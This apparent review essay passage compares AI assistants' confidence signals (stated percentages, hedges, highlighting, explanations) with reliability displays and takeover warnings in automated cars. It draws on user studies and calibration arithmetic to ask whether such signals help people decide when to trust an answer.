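Del and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence with agreement among its sampled answers, using three mid-sized open models and 17 tasks. From a single run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in other technical subjects and 0.69 in the humanities. In law it was 0.57, barely better than chance. Agreement among eight samples did better than stated confidence from one run, and averaging stated confidence over those eight samples did slightly better still. Combining the two methods produced the largest gain.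 With only two samples, the average of agreement and stated confidence reached 0.84 in mathematics, 0.80 in other technical subjects and 0.75 in the humanities, higher than either method alone with eight.

The trivia experiment from September 2026 was more favorable to verbalized confidence than Del's results were, and less favorable to agreement. The confidence that models stated with their answers had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, with calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.05. Agreement with three further samples had an AUROC of only 0.765 and 0.790. All three further samples repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, including a wrong claim about where the ambulance originated. Averaging the two signals did not reliably help. The results may differ from Del's because a slip in a long calculation tends to come out differently each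 time, while a false fact that a model has learned comes out the same.

These AUROC figures rest on very few errors, nine and eight. AUROC is the share of right answers ranked above a wrong answer, averaged over all the wrong answers, so moving one error from the bottom of DeepSeek's ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 0.11. Meyer and colleagues also had to correct the marking by hand, because the automatic scorer had counted several right answers as wrong. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. A right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so there is reason to doubt small differences in the other benchmarks too.

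The same researchers also tried giving each claim its own confidence score, using 100 claims from short biographies. The five false claims averaged 0.83, compared with 0.92 for claims that the subject's Wikipedia article supported, and one false claim scored at least 0.90. Five errors are too few to prove much, but a reader who checked only claims below 0.8 could easily have missed most of them.

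The measurements show that assistants partly meet the first condition for a useful display, which is that the signal tracks the chance of error. The better models' confidence numbers are informative, but how informative they are varies by model, task and prompt. All of these tests use questions with settled answers, so they do not show whether a model's confidence means anything for advice about a career or the tone of an email.

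### What people do when the displayed reliability is wrong

The driving experiments, such as Lee and Pitts's, showed that a mismatched confidence display can do harm. An online experiment examined whether people can tell when a display is wrong.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants guessed first, saw a simulated AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 70% for one group, 80% for another and 60% for the last. After ten practice photos without feedback, participants said whether they thought the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, then did 30 more photos.

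Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident display recognised it as such, and only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident one. Most thought the confidence was about right. They then acted on it:

| Average displayed confidence | Adopted the AI's advice | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (right) | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
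| 80% (too high) | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Here, misuse means following wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting right advice. The advice was equally good in all three groups, but when the label was ten points too high or too low, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit or more. The better models had a calibration error of roughly ten points on the proof exercises.

In a second experiment, a page in the practice phase told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also learned after each photo whether they had been right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three-quarters of those with a wrong display now described it correctly. Most of the improvement must have come from the written statement, because feedback on ten photos can't have taught them much. If a label shows 80% and the truth is 70%, ten results shift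 the odds against the label from even to about 1.3 to 1, by the arithmetic set out below. Even with the statement, a quarter of the participants gave a different answer after ticking a box to confirm that they had understood it.

Knowing that the label was wrong did not help participants much. In the overconfident group, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. People who learned to distrust the number also distrusted the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. The wording of the statement may be part of the reason, because it illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, double the real gap. But the matching statement for the underconfident AI exaggerated in that AI's favour, and participants who read it did not adopt significantly more of the AI's advice. People needed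 a correction they could apply, such as "read 80% as 70%", which Li and colleagues did not test.

A wrong statement about a system's overall reliability seems to do less damage than a wrong label on each case. In two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an automated system was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable (*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, 2015). The true figure was 75%. People who were told 90% judged the automation accurately after the first day, but those who were told 60% still underrated it at the end. The groups differed little in how much they used the automation.

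If this carries over to assistants, users will correct for overclaiming more readily than for too much hedging. This may be because someone who expects nine successes in ten is surprised by the extra failures, while someone who expects six in ten takes every failure as confirmation. But participants practiced one repeated task for days, which gave them enough results to correct a single overall figure, and users of an assistant may not see enough to do the same.

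### How much checking it takes to find out

Suppose an assistant marks many of its answers "90%", but only 70% of them are right. A user who suspects this can test it by checking answers. Each wrong answer triples the odds that the true rate is 70% rather than 90%, because a wrong answer has a probability of 0.3 at the first rate and 0.1 at the second. Each right answer multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Ten typical checks, with seven right answers and three wrong ones, multiply the odds by (0.7/0.9)⁷ × 3³, or about 4.6.

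Statisticians add up logarithms instead of multiplying odds. In natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat, and each check yields on average

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154 nats.

A user who starts from even odds needs ln(20) ≈ 3.0 nats of evidence to reach 20 to 1 against the label, which takes about 20 checks. If they check one answer in ten, they will have read about 200 answers marked "90%" by then. Most people in Li's experiment assumed that the label was right. A user who starts at 10 to 1 in favor of the label needs about 35 checks, or 350 answers, to reach the same odds against it.

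The smaller the error, the more checks a user needs to detect it. If the answers marked "90%" are right only half the time, six checks are enough, but if they are right 85% of the time, a user needs about 245. Users will therefore notice gross overconfidence in ordinary use, but will often miss the moderate overconfidence that current models show.

The figure of 20 is optimistic, because it holds only if the user keeps a tally, every check gives a definite verdict, and the assistant stays the same. Calibration differs between tasks, so a user who checks history answers learns little about the assistant's calibration on tax questions. A model update may also make them start again.

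People check the answers that seem odd to them, which are not a fair sample. Suppose an assistant labels 100 answers "90%" and the label is accurate, so ten are wrong. A user who checks only the ten that look suspicious, and finds six of them wrong, would think the assistant is right 40% of the time. Another user who knows less about the subject and finds nothing suspicious would conclude that the assistant never errs.

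A driver can judge a displayed confidence more easily than an assistant's user can, because the driver can see the fog and the car's position in the lane without having to look anything up. The second condition for a useful display is that people can learn what the signal means, and an assistant's users can do that only if they choose to check.

### How often people check

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 187 users of ChatGPT and similar assistants, mainly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% did so selectively, and 11% never did. These answers probably overstate how often people verify. Some who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically, and the participants, recruited through a university, LinkedIn and email, may be more careful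 than most users. Other surveys find less verification, including an international one, cited in the paper, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

The same survey also asked users whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false output. Of the users, 14% were unsure, including one who had not noticed any but could not rule it out. Another 18% said they had not, but regular users who say this are more likely to have missed errors than to have received none.

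Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied users' behaviour in real conversations instead of relying on self-reports. They used a language model to classify users' replies to assistants' answers in two large collections of conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. The user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases, and continued without doing so in the rest.

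That figure could overstate or understate the share of answers that people verify. Many of these replies only ask the assistant whether it is sure, which puts the question back to the system that made the claim. A user who looks the answer up elsewhere and finds it correct does not show up in the conversation as having checked. The records also leave out every user who read the last answer and closed the window, and one of the collections consists of conversations that people chose to share publicly.

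Some users also question answers far more than others. Among conversations with at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. If a minority does so much of the questioning, a typical user does less than the average suggests, and would take longer to discover that answers labelled "90%" are right only 70% of the time. The one-in-ten rate in the worked example is an assumption, but nothing in the survey or the records suggests it is too low for independent checks.

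Expressions of doubt also don't seem to prompt much more checking in ordinary use. Biswas and Lin found that, after controlling for topic, length and model, the ratio of requests for evidence to acceptances was only about 10% higher after hedged answers than after other answers. Hedged answers may also differ in ways the analysis did not account for, so the hedges may not have caused even this small difference.

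### Code that runs and cars that fail silently

Like drivers, some users of AI assistants can quickly see when something has gone wrong. A programmer who asks for a script can run it and know within seconds whether it crashes. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see whether it returns an error.

The conversation records fit this objection to some extent. Of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14.0% were in the most sceptical tenth, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. Quick feedback can't fully explain the difference, because the share was 12.4% for conversations that began with a search for information, where there is usually nothing to run. Technical help also covers much more than code. The comparison shows that people question technical answers more often, but it doesn't show that the results teach them how far to trust the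 assistant's confidence.

Running code also reveals only some errors. A script that calculates average sales may run without any error message while leaving out every customer with a missing postcode. If the answers marked "90%" are right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, and a test run exposes a third of the faulty ones, the user sees 10% of the scripts fail and 90% apparently succeed, which matches the label. Fast but incomplete feedback can therefore make a false label look correct, and the user will become more certain of it with each script they run. An assistant that runs thorough tests and shows the results would give the programmer feedback closer to what a driver gets from the road, but only for the faults that the tests cover.

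Cars give little feedback about the failures that matter most. On an empty road, a driver may see no sign that a sensor has stopped detecting distant vehicles. Serious failures are also so rare that a driver has almost no chance of learning their frequency from experience. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its automation needs the driver to take over once in 1,000 hours, and the true figure is once in 500. Each hour of driving then yields about 0.0004 nats of evidence, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 against the claim takes roughly 7,800 hours, or 21 years at an hour a day. A user of the assistant that is wrong three times in ten could reach the same odds with 20 checks.

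So the driver's advantage comes from what is visible between failures, such as thickening fog, a faded lane marking, or a car that wanders a little before it corrects itself, rather than from seeing the failures themselves. Drivers can use these signs to judge the automation, and any display about it, long before anything goes wrong. The closest counterpart in an assistant's answer is a source the reader can open and compare with the claim. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the checkable answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33% included a web address. Their records do not preserve everything users saw on screen, so the true share of answers with a usable link may well be higher.

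## What people do when an assistant shows its uncertainty

Links to sources are one of the few cues users of the main assistants regularly get about whether to believe an answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes links and citations as a common design pattern in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although some links misrepresent their source or lead to one that does not exist. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that warnings about possible mistakes are ubiquitous on the major platforms. Some assistants also show how they supposedly reached an answer. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to display summaries of their models' reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

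A standing warning is the same under every answer, so it can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC is 0.5). None of these accounts of standard practice includes confidence scores, and UC Irvine (2025) noted in a January news release that ChatGPT and similar tools did not automatically state how confident they were. Users can ask for a confidence rating, but this was among the least common ways of checking an answer in Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American users.

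Models also hedge unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a user who checked only the hedged answers would miss three-quarters of the errors. As a predictor of error, hedging had an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The questions were hard (these figures imply that about 44% of the answers were wrong), so everyday error rates will differ.

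Some of the questions left out who or what they were about. When the models answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, yet only 27 of 471 such answers stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context. Saying "assuming you mean the 2019 edition" would often be more useful than giving a confidence percentage, because the user can confirm it immediately.

### Hedged wording and confidence labels

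People respond to hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how many people would rely on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it. 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few judgments, the order of neighbouring phrases could be due to chance, but the gap between doubtful and confident wording is too large for chance to explain.

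Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged answers to medical questions in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the hedge was in the first person, while an impersonal hedge, something like "there is uncertainty, but", worked less well. Readers may take the impersonal hedge to mean that doctors disagree, not that the assistant might be wrong.

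*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which neither earlier result shows. The study had 301 participants and used three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

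In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied whether the models said they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and how long their explanations were. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording and also rose with length, although long explanations made people no better at spotting errors (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for a bare statement of about nine words). An assistant that adds three paragraphs of explanation to its doubts may therefore partly undo their effect.

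The researchers then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because no participant saw consistently matched wording across a series of answers. People who did might learn to take the wording more seriously, so the true benefit could be larger.

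Labels beside an answer seem to have less effect. Warren and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Meta showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. The confidence indicators included a label of high or low confidence, a figure of 85% or 30%, and a sentence about whether sources agreed.

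Participants who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who saw a low-confidence indicator rated it at 3.62. The format of the indicator made no significant difference. Participants also rated right answers only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, so they could hardly judge the answers for themselves and made little use of the indicators.

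One reason may be that people interpret confidence percentages differently. Of eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the assistant had already verified the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched interpretations during the interview. The second condition for a useful display, that users can learn what the signal means, therefore fails for some people before they have seen any results.

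The experiment's design also made it hard for any label to show an effect. Participants saw one answer to a question they had not asked, and their rating had no consequences. Warren and colleagues emphasise that the indicators' effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is to be expected, because an estimate of whether an answer is right is of little use to someone who already knows.

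They also suggest that conservative indicators may be preferable, since confident errors damage trust badly. But in the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues, confidence labels that were ten points too low reduced people's accuracy about as much as labels that were ten points too high.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much the effect of hedges depends on where they are placed. In one condition, the researchers hedged all of the AI's wrong contributions and none of its right ones, so the signal was correct by design, like the heartbeat display in the fog. People's acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the right ones hardly changed.

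In another condition, the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, and 69% of its hedges fell on errors. People's acceptance of the errors it hedged fell from 57% to 41%. Their acceptance of correct contributions it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, and their acceptance of errors it didn't hedge rose from 56% to 62%. These differences were not statistically significant, so they are at most a hint. The rise for unhedged errors would make sense, though, if people who have seen an AI hedge start to treat the absence of a hedge as a sign that the AI is right.

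### Why a good score may not improve decisions

On the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues' participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped them judge when the model was right but did not improve their answers. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found much the same for numerical confidence scores in 2020, before the current assistants existed. Palod and colleagues summarise their result as better-calibrated trust without more accurate decisions.

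A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an assistant is 90% reliable on half of its answers and 50% reliable on the other half, and a perfectly calibrated display shows which half each answer belongs to. If the user accepts everything, the score is

(0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 70%.

A user who would be right 60% of the time without help can accept the strong half and override the weak half, which gives

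(0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 75%.

A user who would be right only 40% of the time gets 65% right by doing the same. Their best choice is to accept every answer and stay at 70%, so the display doesn't improve their accuracy, even though they now know exactly how far to trust each answer.

In general, if *s* is the share of answers marked as weak, *w* the assistant's accuracy on them and *h* the user's accuracy on the same questions, then overriding them changes the overall score by

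*s* × (*h* − *w*).

The term *h* is the user's accuracy on the questions that are hard for the assistant. It may be well below their overall accuracy, because these questions are often hard for people too. Every answer in the weak half is marked "50%", so the user needs other knowledge to tell which answers are right.

Steyvers and colleagues' participants were in the position of the 40% user. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. By the formula, being six points less accurate on the 18% of answers they changed should lower their overall score by about one point. The actual losses were close to that. Participants scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%.

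In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew about as much as the AI helper. The 272 participants judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. The helper was a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, not a language model. It was correct for 80% of the 40 Californians in the main task.

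Participants without the helper scored 78.0% on average. Those who saw its predictions scored 79.0%, and those who also knew that it was right 80% of the time scored 79.6%. Neither score was significantly better than the score without help. Participants who saw its confidence in each prediction scored 82.5%, or 33 right answers out of 40, one more than the helper got alone. This small gain is the kind that the calculation predicts when the user is a reasonable substitute for the machine.

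Another group of participants saw where the helper was strong and weak. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to predict where the helper would go wrong, and used it to sort the Californians into groups. Beside each prediction, participants saw the helper's accuracy for similar individuals, such as 82.5%, and its overall accuracy of 80%. These participants scored 81.5% on average.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that this statement calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence score did. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong advice, and the group with the score did slightly better at the task. The statement also gave participants only another percentage, rather than a description such as "less accurate for people who work part-time". Such a description could support functional specificity, because a user could remember it and apply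 it to the next case.

Participants in the experiment had two advantages that an assistant's users often lack. They learned after every decision whether they had been right, and they could draw on everyday knowledge of jobs and pay. By design, four of the helper's eight errors came with misleadingly high figures. Despite these advantages, participants who saw either kind of figure were more likely to accept those four errors than participants who saw only the predictions. They were less likely to accept the other four.

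Drivers also have the advantage that they can nearly always do the task themselves. If the user in the calculation were right 99% of the time on the weak half, the combined score would rise from 70% to 94.5%. A reliability indicator that makes drivers watch the road is useful because they are able to take over. People usually ask an assistant about a drug interaction because they don't know the answer, so when they see a low score, they have no better answer of their own to use instead.

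The contrast is only partial. Thick fog makes driving harder for people as well as for sensors, and a driver who has been looking at a tablet drives worse for the first few seconds after taking over. Assistants' users can also draw on more than their own memory. If looking up the weak half in a reliable source made 80% of it right, the user who knows little would score 85% instead of 70%. A confidence display helps such a user mainly by prompting them to check another source.

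### Arguments for and against an answer

Users who cannot solve a problem might still be able to judge the reasoning behind an answer. Palod and colleagues tested this with maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Their participants had finished high school, so they would mostly struggle to solve the problems but knew the basic concepts. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

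One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
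| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that a one-sided argument raised people's acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. The full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points. These results only partly support their conclusion that both reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right.

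They define false trust as the share of the answers a user accepts that are in fact wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted).

By this measure, the group that saw only the answer did worst, at 47.3%, while the other four groups ranged from 40.9% to 43.9%. The paper's claim that explanations increased false trust over this baseline therefore contradicts its own results. Palod and colleagues attribute this group's poor result to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had the same limits.

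Arguments for and against did best on false trust and were the only addition that clearly improved both columns. This makes them a promising way to express uncertainty in words, since the case against an answer gives readers something specific to look for. But each group made only 200 judgments, and chance could easily produce the gap in overall accuracy between the group that saw these arguments and the one that saw nothing. Even if every judgment were independent, that gap would be only about 1.3 times its standard error.

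Larger experiments give more reason to worry about one-sided explanations. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Sources reduced overreliance, and so did inconsistencies in the explanations of wrong answers. But Biswas and Lin also cite work in which citations increased trust even when they supported the answer only weakly. A source may therefore mislead people who notice it without opening it, even though it protects those who do open it.

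Participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them judge answers correctly. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding the AI in 83.0% of cases and the full reasoning in 56.5%, although they judged slightly more answers correctly with the full reasoning. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged it correctly only 55.8% of the time.

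### The whole answer, each step or each word

Palod and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of explanations, so they designed a task in which people had to rely on what they were shown. Villavicencio and colleagues made it easy to look things up, so they could see whether a confidence display leads people to check other sources. They also varied how detailed the display was, from one figure for the whole answer to one for each word.

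Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions, each with a yes-or-no decision, with the help of answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Most participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Links and a Google search panel were available beside every answer. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information, and each of the other three groups saw a different display:

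- a bar with a single percentage, which the model had stated for the whole answer;
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each;
- red shading behind individual words, which was darker for words with a lower token probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
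|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Marking individual words raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0% (odds ratio 1.62) but did not improve accuracy. As the table shows, agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers. Because the researchers had made half of the answers wrong, the gain from agreeing with more right answers and the loss from agreeing with more wrong ones cancelled out.

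They would not cancel out with a more reliable assistant. If 90% of its answers were right and people behaved as they did here, word-level marking would raise their accuracy from about 79% to 84%. Accepting every answer would still be better, at 90%. Higher agreement can therefore improve accuracy, but this display raised it without helping people choose when to agree.

To explain why red marks make people agree more, Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure readers about individual parts of an answer. If most of an answer is unshaded, readers may take the unshaded text as endorsed by the model. Token probabilities make this worse because they reflect how predictable the wording is. A model may assign similar probabilities to "usually" and "typically", then a high probability to the wrong drug name, so that the display shades the harmless word red and leaves the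 drug name unmarked.

Participants who saw each step marked, however, searched the web for 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2% in the group without a display. They also clicked fewer links, though the paper's figures for the size of the drop are inconsistent. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that people will treat the diagram as a check in itself and stop looking for independent evidence.

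The same data also support a more favourable reading. Participants with step-level marking searched on 15.7% of the questions when the model was right and 33.9% when it was wrong. In the group without a display, people's checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Most of the reduction in searching therefore seems to have come from answers that needed no correction, which is what a good confidence display should achieve. Participants with the marking also checked less than the group without a display while accepting almost exactly as many wrong answers.

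A single figure for the whole answer also seems to have helped people decide when to check it. Participants reported searching the internet for 39.7% of the questions the model got right and 51.2% of those it got wrong. One said a figure of around 50% made them "really dig" for facts. This display lowered people's confidence in their own answers by 0.23 standard deviations, and the step-level display lowered it by 0.40.

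Better-directed searching did not produce better answers. The questions were hard even with a search engine, and one participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right. In the earlier calculation, a check helps only if it makes *h* larger than *w*, and for many of these users it apparently did not. The model's percentages were also often overconfident, and the researchers left them uncorrected to reflect what current systems produce.

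The experiment could also have missed a modest but useful improvement, though its results rule out a large one. Each group gave 384 answers, so the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is about seven percentage points either way, even if all the answers were independent. The five-point gain of the user who is right 60% of the time would fall within that margin.

The results also don't isolate the effect of granularity, because the three displays differed in how the model produced its uncertainty and how the screen presented it, as well as in how finely they divided it. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that this reflects real systems, since each level needs its own method. But the step-level diagram also gave arguments for and against the main claim, and those could have changed people's behaviour even without percentages. The most promising explanations in the entrance-exam experiment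 gave similar arguments.

### Does more detail help?

Earlier work on highlighting shows that what to mark matters at least as much as how finely to mark it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025), in *Generation probabilities are not enough*, highlighted parts of AI-written code that programmers were likely to edit. Warren and colleagues report that programmers finished faster with these highlights and preferred them. Such a highlight marks code the programmer will probably edit, whereas a low token probability may only mean that the same line could be written in several ways. Programmers can also change one line and keep the rest, so they can act on each mark separately.

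The results for ordinary text are mixed. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which highlighting based on factuality made answers easier to validate, and another in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which 400 people worked on logic questions and estimated numbers from images. The experiment compared word-level highlighting with a permanent disclaimer and with advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but people generally didn't get better at choosing when to rely on the model, and some participants became more confident after choosing badly.

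Detail also takes effort to read, as drivers found with the function-specific displays. Assistants' users may notice the effort less, since Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people spent on each question. Some participants called the shaded words "visual noise", but others used them to decide what to check. The larger danger with assistants is that readers misinterpret the detail, by assuming that unmarked words are reliable or that a diagram of the reasoning proves someone has checked it.

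Showing confidence separately for each part of an answer is therefore most likely to help when the user can check or change a part by itself, such as a dose, a citation or a line of code. When the user can only accept or reject the whole answer, as in the medical questions, a single confidence figure is about as useful and leaves less to misread.

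## Takeover warnings in cars and requests for attention from AI agents

A takeover request, unlike a confidence display, has to bring a driver who may be watching a film back into safe control of a moving car within seconds. Most AI agents that ask for attention can wait for the answer. How much this helps the user depends on which part of a takeover is hard.

### From the warning to the first action

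Suppose a car driving itself at 120 km/h detects a crash blocking the lane ahead and sounds a warning. The driver looks up from a film, puts both hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake, works out what is in the way and whether the next lane is free, and then brakes or steers. These steps overlap, and the driver may well be holding the wheel before knowing why the warning sounded.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this sequence and finds that researchers measure takeover time to different endpoints. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with hands on the wheel. Others measure until the driver consciously begins to control the car, which is the definition the review uses. Since nobody can observe a conscious decision, experimenters usually look for a steering movement of more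 than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. A startled driver who stamps on the brake also passes that threshold, so the measure probably counts some reflexes as decisions.

An earlier analysis of 520 cases, cited in the review, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers give an average of only 1.14 seconds, and Liang and colleagues warn that times from simulators and real cars can differ substantially. Takeover time also depends on the situation. In one experiment, younger drivers with no side task needed 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

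The average takeover time is a poor basis for timing a warning, because one that gives the average driver just enough time gives too little to the drivers who take far longer than most.

### Why a fast reaction is not a good takeover

The time budget is how long the car would take to reach the problem if it kept its speed and lane after the takeover request. Many experiments use seven seconds, which is about 233 metres at 120 km/h. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they tested different drivers and situations and judged success differently.

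Drivers react faster when they have less time. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which the review includes, drivers took an average of 2.10 seconds to react when warned five seconds ahead and 2.89 seconds when warned seven seconds ahead. This left them 2.9 seconds to act after the five-second warning and 4.1 seconds after the seven-second warning. Judged by reaction time alone, the five-second warning would rank higher, although it left drivers less time to brake gently or check the next lane. The review reports that short warning times tend to produce overreactions and worse takeovers.

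How quickly drivers get physically ready is an even weaker indicator of how well they take over. Two studies in the review found that the time drivers need to get ready hardly changes from one situation to another, perhaps because returning to the controls is largely a reflex. But working out what to do takes longer on more complicated roads. This fits the heartbeat experiment, where drivers with the display reacted only slightly sooner than the others but kept a much wider safety margin.

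Researchers have no agreed measure of takeover quality, and Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of it in their review. Minimum time to collision is a common one, but drivers can improve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures of the car's movement with measures of the driver's experience, such as workload and comfort.

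To set the budget, the researchers propose adding a buffer to the driver's expected takeover time:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

In the studies where the split could be calculated, the recommended time budgets averaged 2.65 seconds of takeover time and 6.00 seconds of buffer. So most of the budget goes to what the driver does after the first conscious input. This split is rough, because each study tested only a few budgets and its recommendation had to be one of them.

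Liang and colleagues expect takeovers to improve as the time budget grows, then level off and slowly get worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They present this as a hypothesis for future experiments, and one study they cite found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. But the worry about early requests is plausible, because a driver who looks up at an empty road can't tell an early warning from a false one.

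### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

False warnings can outnumber correct ones even when the detector is good. Suppose a program checks each action that an AI agent is about to take and warns the user if it looks wrong. It catches 90% of wrong actions and also fires on 5% of correct ones. If *e* is the share of actions that are wrong, then

share of warnings that are right = 0.9*e* / (0.9*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*)).

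For 1,000 actions, this gives:

| | One action in 100 is wrong | One action in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 10 | 100 |
| Correct warnings | 9 | 90 |
| False warnings | 49.5 | 45 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 15% | 67% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. When errors are rare, 5% of the correct actions outnumber all the errors. Half of the warnings are right only if about one action in 19 is wrong.

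An agent that makes fewer mistakes will therefore produce less believable warnings unless the detector also improves. If errors fall from one in ten to one in 100, the detector must cut its false warnings from 5% of correct actions to about 0.45% for 67% of its warnings to remain correct. Otherwise, users may respond like Tijerina's drivers, some of whom reacted late after the notices had proved unreliable.

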